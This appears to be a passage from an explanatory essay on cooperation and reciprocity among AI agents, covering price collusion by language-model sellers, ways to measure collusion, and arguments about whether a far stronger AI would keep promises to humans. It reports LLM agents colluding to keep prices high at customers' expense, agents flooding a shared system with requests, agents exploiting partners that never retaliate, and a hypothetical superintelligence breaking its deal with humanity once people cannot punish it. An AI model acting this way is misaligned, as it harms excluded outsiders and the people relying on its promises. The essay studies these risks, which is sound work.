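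The information agents receive also matters. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model as a seller. In the first, the model received the raw history of its rival's prices and chose a new price every round, and two such sellers could keep prices high. In the second, it received summaries of its own past profits and made a pricing plan every 25 rounds, and two such sellers moved towards the competitive price. The second method is also cheaper because it queries the model less often. The methods differ in several ways, so the summaries may not fully explain the difference in prices.

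Restricting one seller's information may not protect customers if its rival is unrestricted. Bichler and colleagues paired a seller that saw raw prices with one that couldn't see its rival's prices. The first sometimes set a high price and the second learned to price just below that, so both could charge more than cost.

Taking away information or memory has a broader drawback, because agents need both to reciprocate. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang studied long interactions between language-model agents and found collusion in about 94% of task sequences, but none when the agents lost their memory. An agent that forgets its partner can't return a harmless favour either. Such restrictions therefore suit markets, where the designer wants rivalry, much better than teams.

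Cutting off communication between agents can also do harm. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with automated requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, although sellers could use the same forum to agree on prices. A designer could let the affected outsiders read the forum, but agents can also match prices through a listings board, without a forum.

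To judge any of these measures, a designer has to find out what outsiders lose. Messages are unreliable evidence of this, since agents may discuss a plan they never carry out or collude without discussing it. *Colosseum* (2026) therefore measures collusion by the harm that a subgroup of agents does to the whole group's objective, which also allows comparisons between models and deployment choices. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* used a language model, o3, to score records of simulated auctions for illegal conduct. The share of auctions with high scores ranged from 19% to 75% across the 13 models listed, which included o3 itself. These scores don't measure how much buyers overpaid.

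### Partners an agent can do without

Unlike the customers, a weak partner is part of the relationship, but it can still lose its protection. Suppose a stronger agent receives b a round from a weaker one in return for its service. It could also get v a round without serving anyone, perhaps by doing the partner's work itself or by taking what the partner has. If it keeps serving, it earns (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total. If it stops, it earns b this round, because the partner's service still arrives, and v in every later round. Serving pays if

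(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b + δv/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives δ(b − v) ≥ c. As long as v is less than b, this means

δ ≥ c/(b − v).

If v is 0, this is the basic threshold c/b. The table shows how the threshold changes with v when c = 1 and b = 3.

| What the stronger agent gets per round without serving (v) | Lowest δ at which serving pays |
|---|---|
| **−1** | 1/4 |
| **0** | 1/3 |
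| **1** | 1/2 |
| **1.5** | 2/3 |
| **1.9** | 0.91 |
| **2 or more** | None below 1 |

When v is negative, the partner can harm an agent that neglects it, and this threat protects the partner further. At the other end of the table, the agent earns at least as much alone as it does from the relationship, so patience no longer protects the partner. The weaker partner may be giving as much as it always did, but it has lost its protection only because the stronger agent now has a better alternative.

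If both agents know in advance when v will reach 2, cooperation can unravel long before then, as it does with a known last round. Uncertainty about the date prevents this. If there is a 5% chance each round that the stronger agent will no longer need its partner, a δ of 0.9 falls only to 0.855, still far above 1/3. Both agents do best to cooperate until the change comes, but reciprocity no longer protects the weaker one afterwards.

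David Hume considered the extreme case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among people, but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He wrote that the "laws of humanity" would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain how people treated them, and the creatures could not own property. One side would command and the other obey, which he did not consider a society. In the formula, the stronger side can take all of b and give nothing back, so v equals b.

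Hume thought that people already stood in this relation to animals. He also wrote that their great superiority had tempted Europeans to imagine that they stood in the same relation to Native Americans, and to abandon the restraints of both justice and humanity. So by his own account, kindness had failed to protect the weak. Some later philosophers have used his example to argue against the idea that justice rests on mutual advantage, since the creatures in it seem to deserve more than gentle treatment at their masters' discretion.

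### Promises from a much stronger AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply similar reasoning to AI in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a young AI that doesn't care what people want, but that people could still shut down. People agree to let it grow into a superintelligence in return for its promise to spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful.

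Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break this promise. By the time it can deliver, people have already done their part and can't punish it, so it has no practical reason to give them anything. They accept that a weaker AI might keep its deals, especially if its developers have trained it to talk like an honourable person. But they think we should regard the superintelligence it becomes as a different person, who may not be bound by the earlier promise.

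A binding commitment wouldn't solve the problem, in their view, because people couldn't tell it from a lie or an honest mistake. They compare people to the buyer of a used car that costs $8,000 and is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer needs to be more than 80% sure the car works. If the dealers know the buyer can't check, they will offer broken cars. The AI could offer people tools for inspecting its mind, but people would then have to know whether to trust the tools.

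Agents that can examine how each other make decisions can make such deals. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wrote a program called FairBot, which cooperates in a single prisoner's dilemma if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code is different, and they don't need a future round in which to retaliate. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligences could coordinate in this way, but that people couldn't take part because they can't work out how an AI will make decisions once it has matured. If so, people would be in much the same position as the customers of colluding sellers, excluded from a deal between agents that can hold each other to it.

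This is a strong argument against relying on a promise alone. But it assumes that the AI doesn't care about keeping its promise or about the people it made the promise to, and that nobody else can punish it for breaking the promise.

### Whether motives outlast the incentive

People often keep promises to someone who can no longer help or hurt them, and some have chosen to die rather than break one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection had trouble finding genes that would make people honest only when their reputation was at stake, because the benefits of a good reputation lie far in the future. A general distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve, and it still influences people when honesty doesn't benefit them.

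Motives that formed among equals might persist in an AI for a similar reason. If an agent in training can't easily tell which partners matter to its future, it may learn to treat all of them well. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would produce the same shortcut as evolution did. Even if an AI acquired some preference about promises, they expect a superintelligence would satisfy it in a strange way that did people no good. They compare this to the human taste for ice cream, which has little to do with the reproductive success that shaped our appetites.

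The experiments with small models offer some support for both views. Tennant and colleagues' models kept their habit of cooperating after the reason for it was gone, but this didn't look like concern for the partner. Piche and colleagues' agents were more flexible, and they were the ones that exploited partners who never retaliated.

How people treat machines is another partial test, since people learned to reciprocate with one another and a machine presumably has no feelings to hurt. In *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), participants in Spain played prisoner's dilemmas against either a person or an artificial agent that acted on a person's behalf. They were as likely to cooperate with the artificial agent as with a person in one-shot games, but less likely to do so in repeated games.

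The researchers also asked participants what they expected their partners to do. Some defected even though they expected their partner to cooperate, and participants were more likely to do this to an artificial agent than to a person. Distrust can't explain those choices, because these participants expected cooperation. They were exploiting their partners at the expense of the people those partners represented.

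Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) also found that people adjust to the kind of partner they have. In repeated games with no fixed end, a theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted behaviour better when people played against algorithms that maximised profit. People may calculate more when they think their partner does too.

It is less clear whether people retaliate against machines as they do against one another. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports experiments with more than 6,000 participants, who gave up their own money to punish unfair machines as often as unfair people. But *People act more rationally when interacting with AI, new research finds*, a BlueSky Education press release about research at University College Dublin, reports that participants were more willing to accept an unfair offer from an AI. They could accept 10 cents of a dollar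 while their partner got 90, or refuse and leave both with nothing. The researchers suggest that people may have been adapting to a partner they believed to be highly logical, an explanation that could also apply to human partners.

Together these studies suggest that the habits people form with each other extend only partly to machines. The machines in the repeated games weren't even helpless, since they could respond in later rounds. The studies are about human motives, though, and an AI's motives could be more or less stable.

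### Making others respond

Someone else may be able to respond on a weak partner's behalf. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose using the law for this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that people and capable AIs with different goals would by default face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has a reason to disable the other first. They would give AIs basic rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI that could keep what it earned and enforce its agreements would gain from a long series of small exchanges with people, and would lose those gains if it attacked them.

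In the formula, such rights increase what the AI gets from continuing to trade. Courts can also reduce v by taking back whatever a stronger party seizes.

Others can even protect someone who never gives anything back. Suppose the agent exchanges favours with m equal partners, who will all withdraw for good if it fails to serve one weak partner. It earns m(b − c) − c a round by serving everyone. If it is going to abandon the weak partner, it does best to stop serving all the others at the same time, which earns it mb this round and nothing afterwards. Serving everyone pays if

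δ ≥ (c/b)(m + 1)/m.

In the running example, the patience threshold is 2/3 with one equal partner and 0.4 with five, and it approaches the usual 1/3 as the number of partners grows. An agent with many partners therefore needs very little extra patience to look after someone who can't repay it, as long as those partners insist that it does.

They may not insist, because each of them would have to give up a useful partner to punish the neglect. They could all do better by agreeing to overlook it, which would be collusion again, with the weak partner as the outsider. The arrangement also fails if one agent can do without everyone else, the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. The legal approach looks more promising for a world with many AIs of similar strength that all depend on the same economy and courts.

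Trade theory offers some further hope. Even an agent that does everything better than its partner can gain from trade if its time is limited, because it can leave the partner the tasks at which its own advantage is smallest. But the agent might gain still more by taking the land, energy or equipment that the partner uses, and this argument doesn't rule that out.

### Training with partners who cannot repay

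A designer can try to train agents to help those who can't repay them, instead of relying on others to respond. Adding such partners to the pool isn't enough. If an agent's reward is only its own payoff, it loses 1 every time it helps one of them, so it learns to recognise them and stop helping them. This training could make the problem worse.

Weak partners become worth serving if they may recover. Suppose a partner that can't return favours has a chance g each round of becoming able to. Once able, it will exchange favours permanently with an agent that has served it throughout, and refuse one that hasn't. At δ = 0.9, the later relationship is worth 20 from the round in which it starts, or 18 when valued one round earlier. Helping is therefore worthwhile if g is above one in eighteen. A designer could arrange this by having agents regularly swap between strong and weak positions and remember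 how others treated them. However, the agents would still serve one another instrumentally, and would have a reason to learn which partners will never recover.

For an agent to benefit from helping a partner who can never return the help, its reward has to include the partner's payoff, as it sometimes did for Baker's agents. In the running example, any weight above 1/3 on the partner's payoff is enough. The penalty in Tennant and colleagues' experiment wouldn't make such help worthwhile, because it applied only to defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and a helpless partner can never cooperate.

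Agents that help without expecting a return can be exploited by partners that could repay but choose not to. If they can see when a partner has an opportunity to help, they can limit their losses by withdrawing only when it passes one up. This gives partners a reason to hide their opportunities, as in the favour-trading models, or to pretend to be weak. The designer has to decide how much exploitation to accept, since an agent that demands proof of helplessness will sometimes abandon a partner that can't repay.

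Helpless partners in training should also vary in what they need, how they look and why they can't repay. Otherwise agents may learn to help only one recognisable type. The designer can keep a few types out of training and use them in the later test with a partner who can't repay, which an agent that has learned to help only familiar types is likely to fail.
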